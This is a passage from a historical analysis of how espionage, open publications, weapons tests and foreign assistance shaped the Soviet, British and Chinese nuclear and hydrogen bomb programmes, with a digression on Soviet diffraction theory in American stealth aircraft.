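- Oscar Seborer sent information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

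The list may still be incomplete, since historians identified Seborer only in 2019 and have never identified another source who reported on plutonium.

Most of this was information about technique, but the spies also reported on American progress. Hall said in the 1990s that he had only meant to tell the Soviet Union that a bomb project existed, but a Soviet intelligence file records that he wanted the country to keep up with the experiments and construction. In 1945 agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July. The test took place on 16 July. After the war, Fuchs's information showed Soviet leaders how few bombs the United States had. The American stockpile was nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union.

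Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Compartmentalization limited what most employees could betray, but the people who designed the bomb had to know how it worked. Groves admitted after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing careless talk rather than finding disloyal employees. He also worried that Congress would discover the project's cost. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, split the job of catching spies.

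### How Kurchatov used the material

Having two sources for the bomb design eased the fear of disinformation that had held up the MAUD report. American counter-intelligence could have planted a false design through one spy, but it would have had to control both to make their accounts match. This mattered greatly to the Soviet project's leaders, because they had reason to expect execution if the first test failed.

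Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the information came from. He kept the papers to himself, apart from some he shared with Khariton, and presented promising lines of research as his own ideas in meetings and seminars. Some colleagues admired his scientific intuition, while others assumed that a separate Soviet group had already worked on the same problem. Many learned the truth only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

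In a wartime letter to the official supervising the project, Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. His secrecy about its source must have reduced this benefit, because scientists who did not know that a suggestion came from a working American programme had to do the research to confirm it. The stolen papers often helped these scientists choose what to investigate but did not save them the work.

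### Why the first Soviet bomb followed the American design

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly and had information about that design. Stalin also thought the American route would be the fastest and most reliable.

The materials available also pushed the Soviet Union towards the implosion design, which the spies had described in detail. With enough highly enriched uranium, it would have started with the simpler gun design, but its enrichment plants produced none until 1951. It therefore had to use plutonium, which needs implosion.

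Fuchs reported that reactor plutonium splits spontaneously, which makes it unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. This warning may have been as valuable as the drawings. Soviet physicists expected plutonium to work in a bomb, but they had no samples to measure. Without the warning, they might have designed a plutonium gun and discovered the problem only after their own reactors had produced some plutonium. Los Alamos had to change its plans for this reason in 1944.

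The Soviet designers later improved on the bomb they had copied. In 1951 they tested one with half the weight and about twice the explosive force, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. They could not have built it in 1949, because it used enriched uranium as well as plutonium. A design that had already worked was probably the better choice for a first test, despite its extra weight.

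### Uranium as the bottleneck

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It had barely prospected for the metal, and the known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped. The old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia could not supply enough. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe provided most of the uranium for the early project.

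The Soviet atomic project had a workforce of more than 600,000 in 1951, according to official figures that Holloway described to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. About half mined or prospected for uranium, roughly 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe and more than 100,000 in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works.

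In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany with a Soviet search party and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone. Khariton told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, the 100 tons saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. In other accounts, the year was saved on the later reactor that made plutonium for the bomb. A year saved on that reactor would be much stronger evidence that the find sped up the bomb, because the project could not test one without the plutonium.

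The project later lost time on the same step. Holloway said in the museum interview that problems forced the Soviet Union to shut its first plutonium production reactor for a year. He was speaking from memory, so the exact length is uncertain, but finished bomb drawings could not have made up for any long stoppage.

Finishing the design sooner may not lead to an earlier test if the plutonium is not ready. Suppose enough plutonium is ready in June 1949, and the first test takes place two months after both the plutonium and the design are ready. The design dates below are invented to illustrate this.

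| How the project gets its design | Design ready | Plutonium ready | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stolen plans | January 1948 | June 1949 | August 1949 |
| Works alone and takes one year longer | January 1949 | June 1949 | August 1949 |
| Works alone and takes three years longer | January 1951 | June 1949 | March 1951 |

If the stolen plans save one year of design work, the test happens no earlier. If they save three years, the test happens only nineteen months earlier, because the plutonium isn't ready until seventeen months after the design is finished.

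The real dates don't settle whether the stolen design saved time. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested an implosion bomb a little over two years later. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in spring 1946, so at the same pace it would have had its own design by mid-1948, about a year before the Soviet test. On that assumption, the stolen design saved no time. But Los Alamos had exceptional experts and could measure real plutonium in 1944. A Soviet team without Fuchs's warning might well have needed several years more.

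Espionage may also have sped up plutonium production. The spies supplied reactor data and reports on plutonium as well as bomb designs, and each month saved on this step could have brought the test forward by a month.

### Estimates of the time saved

Several of the published estimates draw on Holloway's book. Holloway estimated that without spying the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952, based on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering and on how far Soviet fission research had got by 1941. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, cites the book when he says that spying saved "a year or two". Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view as "months or even years". Because these figures share a source, their rough agreement adds little evidence.

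Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told The Independent that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years", and said a cross-section of the American prototype was particularly helpful. His estimate deserves some weight because it diminishes his own team's achievement, which he otherwise defended. However, the savings on design were easiest to see at his laboratory, and the plutonium came from elsewhere.

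Gordin doubts that spying saved the Soviet Union any time. The laborious checking of stolen data supports this view, as does the history of the uranium supply. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* names the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy as the main causes of delay. A stolen bomb design could do little about these problems, and Soviet scientists had started on the physics in the middle of the war.

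The Soviet Union's first supplies of enriched uranium, in 1951, provide a rough check on the larger estimates of how much time the stolen designs saved. Even if Soviet designers had failed to make implosion work on their own, they could have built a gun bomb once they had enough of this uranium. A first test in 1951 or 1952 would therefore have been plausible without the stolen designs, which are unlikely to have saved much more than three years. The check is imperfect because stolen information also helped with enrichment, and the Soviet Union might have put more effort into enrichment if it had lacked a plutonium design.

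The usual estimate that stolen designs saved the Soviet Union one to two years is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule out zero or three. Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb might have mattered politically. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the United States from intervening. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a later Soviet bomb could have delayed or even prevented the Korean War.

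### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves had tried to preserve the American lead by controlling ore as well as information. According to Gordin, he gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, through an Anglo-American purchasing body called the Combined Development Trust. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the Soviet Union also often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best Western ore had at least 50 per cent.

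*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the theft of the implosion design undermined this strategy. The Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design let the Soviet Union build a bomb from plutonium, which it could produce sooner, instead of uranium-235.

This argument is persuasive about the design, but the plutonium route itself was public knowledge by August 1945, so the ore monopoly could not have kept the Soviet Union from trying it. The monopoly was also vulnerable regardless of espionage, because uranium was poorly explored rather than rare, and large-scale prospecting soon found more. Control of the known ore slowed the Soviet project considerably, and espionage probably shortened the period in which that control could slow it.

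### The Soviet schedule and the CIA's forecast

Kurchatov originally planned to have a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date, and further delays pushed the test of the plutonium bomb back to August 1949, about two years late. The test still came nearly four years before mid-1953, which the CIA had thought the most likely date.

In October 1946 the agency first forecast a Soviet bomb for some time between 1950 and 1953, and it then moved towards the later date. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 "remotely possible". It also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was consistent with the missed target but did not show how ambitious that target had been.

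The analysts based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested their first bomb about thirty-one months after starting that reactor. Adding thirty-one months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the CIA called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946. If the analysts had known this, the same method would have given July 1949, a month before the real test.

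They expected a much later date mainly because they trusted their figures for Soviet uranium, which came from pre-war geological surveys. Steury describes strong evidence against those figures. From December 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. Output soon reached thirty tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant.

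That much calcium was enough to make up to sixty tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts recognized that this meant two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to run them. When they raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in 1948, they increased the number of bombs they expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first one. Because the Americans were confident in the ore monopoly, they discounted evidence that the Soviet Union was getting around it.

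American forecasters also watched for the wrong methods. The CIA followed Soviet heavy-water production without knowing that the Soviet Union had chosen a graphite reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Groves based his still longer forecasts partly on the testimony of industrialists. One from Union Carbide told a committee that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant without American knowledge, according to War on the Rocks, but a plutonium bomb did not require such a plant.

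The CIA analysts barely considered espionage in their calculations. As late as July 1950, after Fuchs had confessed, they did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, put more weight on the analysts' lack of access to Soviet laboratories and scientists, and on their low opinion of Soviet science. Better access might have corrected the uranium figures, but the Bitterfeld reports show that the analysts could also dismiss good information when they had it.

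US intelligence analysts repeated their mid-1953 forecast for the first Soviet atomic bomb on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. They repeated it again on 20 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the test.

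## What rivals learn from publications, announcements and tests

Debris that American aircraft collected in September 1949 proved that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed the debris, later testified that it also gave considerable evidence about the type of bomb and how the Soviet Union had made it. The United States learned this without a spy, and the Soviet Union had by then been learning from open American sources for four years, beginning with an official history of the Manhattan Project.

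### The Smyth Report

The American government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the atomic bomb project, on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Its author, Henry Smyth, was a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. Groves allowed its release despite his strict views on secrecy. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and they expected the Soviet Union to discover most of the contents anyway. They also wanted a single approved account to mark the line between open and secret information. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project and journalists were investigating it, and Groves could not control what they would reveal. He feared that their disclosures might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

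Smyth wrote openly about the physics, explaining why a reactor works better with lumps of uranium spaced through graphite than with a uniform mixture. Neutrons slow down in the graphite between the lumps, so fewer of them meet uranium at the speeds at which uranium-238 readily absorbs them. He also defined the number on which the project depended, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the ratio of new neutrons to the free neutrons that produced them. If 100 neutrons produce 105 new ones, *k* is 1.05 and the chain reaction grows, but it dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's value in the autumn of 1941 was only 0.87, but Smyth added that everyone expected purer materials and a better arrangement to raise it.

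In 1940 Szilard fought to keep graphite's promise as a reactor moderator out of the journals, and Turner held back his paper on plutonium. The US government published both ideas five years later in the Smyth Report, which also quoted Lawrence's 1941 proposal to make plutonium in a reactor and extract it by ordinary chemistry.

The Smyth Report left out implosion, which Soviet spies had already described to Moscow. Some of what it included was useful because it helped readers rule out options. Smyth wrote that a Chicago team had found beryllium about as good a moderator as graphite, but that the project hardly used it because it was so hard to produce in quantity. A reader in Moscow could therefore skip that experiment. Gordin thinks even the omissions hinted at which methods would probably fail.

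Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to separating isotopes (forms of an element, such as uranium-235 and uranium-238) and as a checklist of the problems they would have to solve. It was also a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the government drafted into the project. They could read the report because it was public, whereas Kurchatov could not show them the papers that spies had stolen.

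Groves and his critics disagreed about which knowledge would help a rival most. Groves wanted to protect the most advanced technical details, while his critics worried about the time a rival would save by knowing the general outline. Gordin judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong". The Soviet bottleneck supports his view, since most of the project's effort went into mines, reactors and plants, where a general guide helped many people at once. But neither side yet knew how much the spies had taken, and the stolen details made the published outline more valuable than Groves had reason to expect.

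### Hiroshima as a demonstration

Stalin already knew about the American bomb when President Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Soviet agents had reported the coming plutonium test, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Three Soviet participants in the conference wrote in their memoirs that, after Truman's remark, Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project.

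Hiroshima still shocked Soviet leaders, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, partly because the bomb was more destructive than they had anticipated. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. It created a special committee of nine people, two of them scientists, and a directorate to manage the new plants. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

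The project's leaders had wanted much less before this change. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about 1,000 people at the time. So the end of the war in Europe had not been enough to produce a crash programme.

Hiroshima changed the priorities of the politicians who controlled Kurchatov's budget. They had seen what the weapon did to a city, and Stalin expected the Americans to use it for diplomatic pressure. The feasibility of a bomb cannot have been the main news for Kurchatov himself, who had read the MAUD report in 1942.

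Some scientists, including Bohr, had wanted to tell Stalin about the Manhattan Project before the United States used the bomb, and an American advisory committee eventually recommended doing so. Holloway once shared Bohr's hope that telling Stalin could lead to cooperation, but gave up that hope while writing his book. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though an honest statement at Potsdam might have reduced the distrust that followed.

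American demonstrations also gave Beria, who did not trust his scientists, a witness who could check their work. In 1946 the United States invited two Soviet observers to its tests in the Pacific. One of them, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, later watched the first Soviet test. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up and asked him whether it looked like the American ones.

### Two Soviet teams and one stolen report

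The first American concept for a hydrogen bomb, later called the *classical Super*, was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb at one end would heat some of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from fusion would spread the reaction along the cylinder. A longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion. Tritium, a still heavier and very scarce form of hydrogen, fuses at a lower temperature, so the designers planned to use it to help start the reaction.

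Soviet leaders learned of work on the hydrogen bomb from spies and newspapers at about the same time. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the London *Times* reported in October 1945 Mark Oliphant's claim that scientists could now produce a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used against Japan. Beria had a physicist question Bohr in Copenhagen about such a bomb, and Bohr dismissed the idea. His answer did not convince the Soviet project's leaders, but it did encourage them to concentrate on the fission bomb first.

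On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact in London a detailed description of the classical Super as it stood in 1946. Stalin had a translation within six weeks, and in June his government ordered two teams to study whether such a bomb was possible. Yakov Zeldovich, who had been working on the problem since 1946, received the stolen papers. A second team, under Igor Tamm at the Physics Institute in Moscow, was told to check and refine the Zeldovich group's calculations but was not allowed to see the papers.

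In the autumn of 1948 Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's team, proposed a different design, with alternating layers of deuterium and uranium-238 around a fission bomb. Fusion in one layer would release fast neutrons that split the uranium in the next. Sakharov called it the *Sloika*, after a layered Russian pastry, and English writers usually call it the Layer Cake. In March 1949 another member, Vitaly Ginzburg, suggested using lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel, a solid that needs no refrigeration. The lithium turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons inside the bomb.

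When Ginzburg made this proposal, he assumed that deuterium and tritium fuse about as readily as two deuterium nuclei. They actually fuse many tens of times more readily. Soviet intelligence had the American measurements, but secrecy kept them from the Soviet scientists who needed them. When Khariton asked for permission to show them to Tamm, officials objected that this would introduce "extra" people to the stolen documents. They sent Tamm the numbers on 27 April without naming the source. By then the American journal *Physical Review* had already published similar data in its 15 April issue.

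The classical Super failed in both countries. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes how American calculations in 1950 undermined it within months. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett found that it would need far more tritium than Edward Teller, its champion, had assumed. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that heat would probably escape from the deuterium faster than fusion could replace it. Zeldovich's Soviet team reached the same conclusion only at the end of 1953, after years of work on their version, the *Truba* (Tube).

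In 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote that the Soviet Union would have wasted a lot of effort if it had followed Fuchs's information. He was right about the Tube, the Soviet design that drew on that information, but the same papers had prompted the government to set up Tamm's team, which found a design that worked. Teller had proposed a similar layered design, the Alarm Clock, in 1946 while he was deeply committed to the Super, which suggests that Sakharov's success didn't depend on his never having been shown the American concept.

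### Truman's announcement

In June 1949 a conference at the Soviet weapons laboratory reviewed work on the hydrogen bomb and recommended going ahead. Beria took no action because he was preoccupied with the coming fission test, and he still did not act in the months after that test succeeded.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a Soviet government committee discussed its own hydrogen bomb within four days. On 26 February the government adopted resolutions to develop both the Layer Cake and the Tube designs and to produce tritium. The first priority was a Layer Cake weighing up to five tons with a yield of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, by 1954. In a letter to Stalin, Beria argued that the bomb would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed one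 because its enemy would have one.

When Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, the Americans did not know how to build one, and the only design they were seriously pursuing failed that year. His statement revealed an intention, but Soviet leaders treated it as a forecast of American capability. It prompted them to start a full programme that February, though they would probably have started one eventually, because their scientists had recommended it and work on the fission bomb was no longer delaying it.

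### Four tests

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problems of the Super. Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel, because very dense fuel loses heat more slowly. Teller suggested using the fission bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. A heavy case reflects the radiation onto the capsule and squeezes it from all sides. Such two-stage bombs can have almost unlimited yields.

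| Date | Country and test | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | Over 10 megatons | Two stages, with liquid deuterium; weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, Layer Cake | 400 kilotons | One stage; small enough for an aircraft to carry |
| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | About 15 megatons | Two stages, with solid lithium deuteride; easily adapted for aircraft |
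| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two stages; dropped from an aircraft, with the yield deliberately halved for safety |

After the Soviet test of 1953, a panel that included Bethe and Fermi examined the debris. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the panel identified enriched uranium as the fissile material, estimated how much of it the bomb had contained and worked out how much of the energy came from fusion. It concluded that the bomb had only one stage. Bethe later said that the analysis had also made the bomb's alternating layers clear. This is strong evidence that a competent laboratory could learn a great deal about a bomb's design from its fallout.

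### Did fallout give away the American design?

Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Soviet Union may have learned the principle of the two-stage bomb from the debris of the American Mike test. Fusion in a highly compressed capsule releases enormous numbers of neutrons in a very small space. Nearby uranium nuclei absorb many of them in quick succession and turn into heavy isotopes that do not occur in nature. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the Mike debris. A good laboratory could infer from the proportions of the heavy isotopes that something much stronger than chemical explosives had compressed the fuel.

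Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this inference was the "key to the whole business". He also thought the Soviet Union would have needed about three years, the time between Mike and RDS-37, to analyse the debris and build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later if the United States had not tested its own. Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they did not know whether Soviet scientists had used the fallout.

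Their best example was Britain, which regularly received samples of Soviet debris from the United States for a second opinion. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that debris from the 1955 Soviet test had given them the idea of compression. This is a recollection of a conversation, though Bethe was in a good position to understand what he heard. But fallout does not explain every case. Bethe was puzzled that China had built a hydrogen bomb so quickly, while France, which had been well ahead of it in fission bombs, took much longer.

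The editors of a Soviet physics journal published a translation of the article in 1991, hoping that Soviet weapons designers would respond. One response, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* by Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, appeared in 1996, after Russia had lifted some restrictions. Documents released since then have weakened the fallout theory considerably.

Soviet officials apparently knew very little about Mike. Holloway cites a 1953 memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's successor as premier, which said only that the Americans had probably conducted a test with some thermonuclear element and did not give the yield. A month after Mike, Beria had urged the weapons laboratory to finish the Layer Cake because the Americans had tested something related to "devices of this type". If he meant this literally, he wrongly believed that Mike's design was similar to the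 Layer Cake's.

The Soviet Union collected debris from Bravo in 1954, using aircraft over China and its own territory. Holloway says scientists could tell from the debris that the bomb was thermonuclear but did not work out the design. In November 1955, just before they tested RDS-37, the project's leaders wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, though they thought it likely because of the size of the American explosions. If they had learned the principle from American fallout, they would have had no reason for this doubt.

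Wellerstein and Geist add that if a spy had supplied the idea, the Soviet security services would have had a motive to claim credit, because Sakharov later became a prominent dissident and the claim would have damaged his reputation.

What Soviet scientists already knew also weakens the fallout theory. In January 1949 Sakharov had suggested using an extra plutonium charge to compress the Layer Cake before it exploded. On 14 January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, he and Zeldovich sent Khariton a sketch of a heavy box with a fission bomb at one end and a Layer Cake at the other. According to Goncharov, they expected hot gas to compress the Layer Cake and did not realize that they could use radiation. Isotopes in fallout could have confirmed that the Americans had achieved strong compression, but would not have shown directly how.

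The timing Bethe found convincing has another explanation. Goncharov, who worked on RDS-37, dates the Soviet discovery of radiation compression to March and April 1954, about twenty months before the test. Ulam and Teller wrote up their idea in March 1951, about twenty months before Mike. Both countries therefore took a similar time to turn the idea into a bomb, and the tests were three years apart because the Soviet Union had the idea three years later.

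### What Bravo revealed

Bravo helped the Soviet Union find the design, although the fallout probably did not reveal it. Goncharov writes that news of the explosion convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed. They had just abandoned the Tube, and their attempts to raise the Layer Cake's yield to several megatons were going badly. The American method could not be a version of either, which left a two-stage bomb. Zeldovich and Sakharov already had a sketch of one but were pessimistic about making it work. After Bravo, they and their colleagues returned to it and found the missing mechanism within weeks.

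Soviet scientists could draw this conclusion only because they had already ruled out the alternatives. A country that had not studied the Tube and the Layer Cake would have learned from the same explosion that large hydrogen bombs were possible, but little about which design to choose. It is hard to say how much time Bravo saved. The January sketch suggests that Soviet scientists were close, but a government resolution of November 1953 had committed many of them to the enlarged Layer Cake, and without Bravo they might have stayed with it for longer.

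Both countries may also have had an earlier clue that they did not use. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) notes that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed a patent involving radiation compression in May 1946, and that Fuchs included the idea in the papers he gave the Soviet Union in 1948. Both countries had the idea years before they recognized its importance. According to Goncharov, the Soviet Union missed it because Khariton's team thought a shock wave could ignite the tritium mixture in the Tube more simply. The team therefore made the radiation version a backup and never analysed it. In the stolen papers, this crucial technique was a minor part of a design that did not work.

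De Geer also reports a possible leak in the opposite direction. Arnold Kramish, an American official who followed the Soviet project, told De Geer that he had given Ulam intelligence about Soviet attempts to compress fusion fuel with magnetic fields shortly before Ulam had his idea. Kramish strongly believed that this intelligence had inspired Ulam. The claim rests on Kramish's memory, and Bethe connected the idea with Ulam's work on more efficient fission bombs.

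### Bush's proposal to postpone the first test

In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to postpone the Mike hydrogen bomb test, partly because it would give the Soviet Union information. He had seen how much American scientists learned from the debris of the 1949 Soviet atomic test, and he was sure Soviet scientists would learn from American debris too. The test went ahead three days before the presidential election. Oppenheimer had shared Bush's concern, and his opposition to the test counted as evidence against him at his 1954 security hearing.

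Bush's other reason was diplomatic. He thought the only agreement the United States could reach with the Soviet Union was to conduct no more tests. Neither side would need inspectors, because each could detect the other's explosions immediately. He believed the Mike test ended this possibility, and told the hearing that those who had pushed the test through without trying for an agreement had "a great deal to answer for".

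Judging by the Soviet evidence, Bush was probably wrong about what Mike's debris would reveal, but right that American tests would help the Soviet programme. A ban that held would also have prevented Bravo. It would have had to stop the Soviet test of the Layer Cake too, which a resolution of December 1951 had scheduled for March 1953. The United States never proposed this ban, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it.

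The United States learned about Soviet weapons from their fallout, so a ban on testing would have deprived it of this information. Teller later regretted not using this argument against the 1963 treaty that moved tests underground. He complained that the Soviet tests that followed no longer provided information about the direction of Soviet work.

### Soviet theory in American stealth aircraft

The United States also benefited from what Soviet scientists published. In the 1970s it began to develop stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect by radar. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, explains that the aim was to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. An aircraft's *radar cross-section* measures how strongly it reflects radar, and it varies with the fourth power of the detection distance:

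radar cross-section ∝ (detection distance)⁴

The designers therefore had to reduce the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000. They did this mainly by changing its shape, which meant calculating how the new shape would scatter radio waves.

The available theory of this scattering, called *diffraction*, had gaps. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute, found a way to account for them and published his work openly in Russian. A US Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical literature brought it to the American designers. In particular, the team at the aircraft company Northrop recognized it as a breakthrough and used it. Ufimtsev had also been following unclassified American research on the same subject.

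Northrop could use Ufimtsev's theory because it had formed its own group of radar physicists in the early 1960s, and the Air Force had funded university research on radar scattering since the 1950s. Ufimtsev's paper clearly helped the American programme, but how each company organized its work decided the first contest. Northrop's rival Lockheed, which had put radar experts in charge of its design, won and built the F-117 attack aircraft. Northrop had compromised with engineers who wanted an aircraft that flew well. Its approach succeeded later, when it won the contract for the B-2 bomber in 1981.

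Soviet analysts knew about the American stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, from reading US trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The United States acknowledged the programme in 1980 and disclosed the F-117 in 1988. The press was much less useful for judging how well the aircraft worked. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres, a factor of five million.

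According to Westwick, the CIA did not entirely mind these leaks, because reports that mixed fact and fantasy made it harder for Soviet analysts to judge what the stealth aircraft could do. He adds that the publicity also helped the United States because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Soviet military theorists included stealth in a theory of how new technology would transform warfare. American analysts who studied the Soviet response came to better understand the importance of their own aircraft.

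## Direct help, skilled people and the limits of copying

Northrop could use a Soviet physicist's theory because it already employed radar specialists. A friendly government can supply this skill directly by lending experts, training engineers and handing over equipment. Britain gained such experience at Los Alamos during the Second World War, and China received Soviet training and equipment in the 1950s. Both countries lost their partner's help before they had a bomb and then built one on their own.

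### Britain after the Atomic Energy Act

The British team at Los Alamos had only 19 members, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their expertise included explosives and hydrodynamics, the physics of moving fluids, which implosion depends on. The British and Americans learned from each other. According to the chapter on the bomb that MacKenzie wrote with Spinardi for his book *Knowing Machines*, the Americans at first treated implosion too mathematically and got most of their intuitive grasp of it from the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor.

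The partnership ended with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the original bill had offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. Under the final version, passing on "restricted data", whether civilian or military, was punishable by death.

Britain started its own bomb project in 1947 and decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had left their written records there under an agreement with the Americans, so they helped write a manual from memory. They hoped it would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs was particularly useful because spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of the project and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers out of the laboratory.

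The manual saved less work than hoped. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had not worked on every part and often didn't know how to make the parts they could describe. They knew little about plutonium metal, and they had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were in American files. In November 1944 British planners had imagined a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

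Britain's copy was not exact either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. William Penney, the Los Alamos veteran who led the project, therefore changed the central part of the design in September 1950, and his team changed it again in 1951.

Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, about five years after starting. The Manhattan Project had taken about three. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the slower pace partly to the missing data, but also to government bodies that were reluctant to release skilled staff and to Britain's smaller budget for producing plutonium. They don't estimate how long the cut-off delayed the bomb. Five years is a very loose upper limit on that delay, because Britain would have needed plutonium from its Windscale reactors even without the cut-off. Plutonium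 supply and parts of the design both caused serious problems in the last year, so it is hard to tell which limited the pace.

### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China received far more equipment and training than Britain had, but less information about the bomb itself. The Soviet Union supplied a reactor, a cyclotron and design data for a uranium separation plant, and it trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. It also promised a prototype bomb in a 1957 agreement, but it never delivered one, and it withdrew its experts in 1960.

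Only two of these experts were weapons designers. The Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When they left, they shredded their papers on implosion, but so poorly that the Chinese could still read and use them. Even so, MacKenzie and Spinardi think the Soviet Union gave China less detail about bomb design than it had received from Fuchs.

The Chinese therefore had to design the weapon themselves. They began with a uranium implosion bomb, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and France had begun with plutonium. The programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned the basics of finding and refining uranium. Like earlier programmes, it struggled mostly with engineering rather than nuclear physics.

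China tested its first bomb in October 1964, four years after the experts left, so their departure can have delayed the test by roughly four years at most. MacKenzie and Spinardi again give no estimate. The length of the delay depends on which step was slowest. A prototype would have shortened the design work, but China would still have had to enrich its own uranium. If enrichment was the slowest step, losing advice on building and running the plants delayed the bomb more than losing the prototype did.

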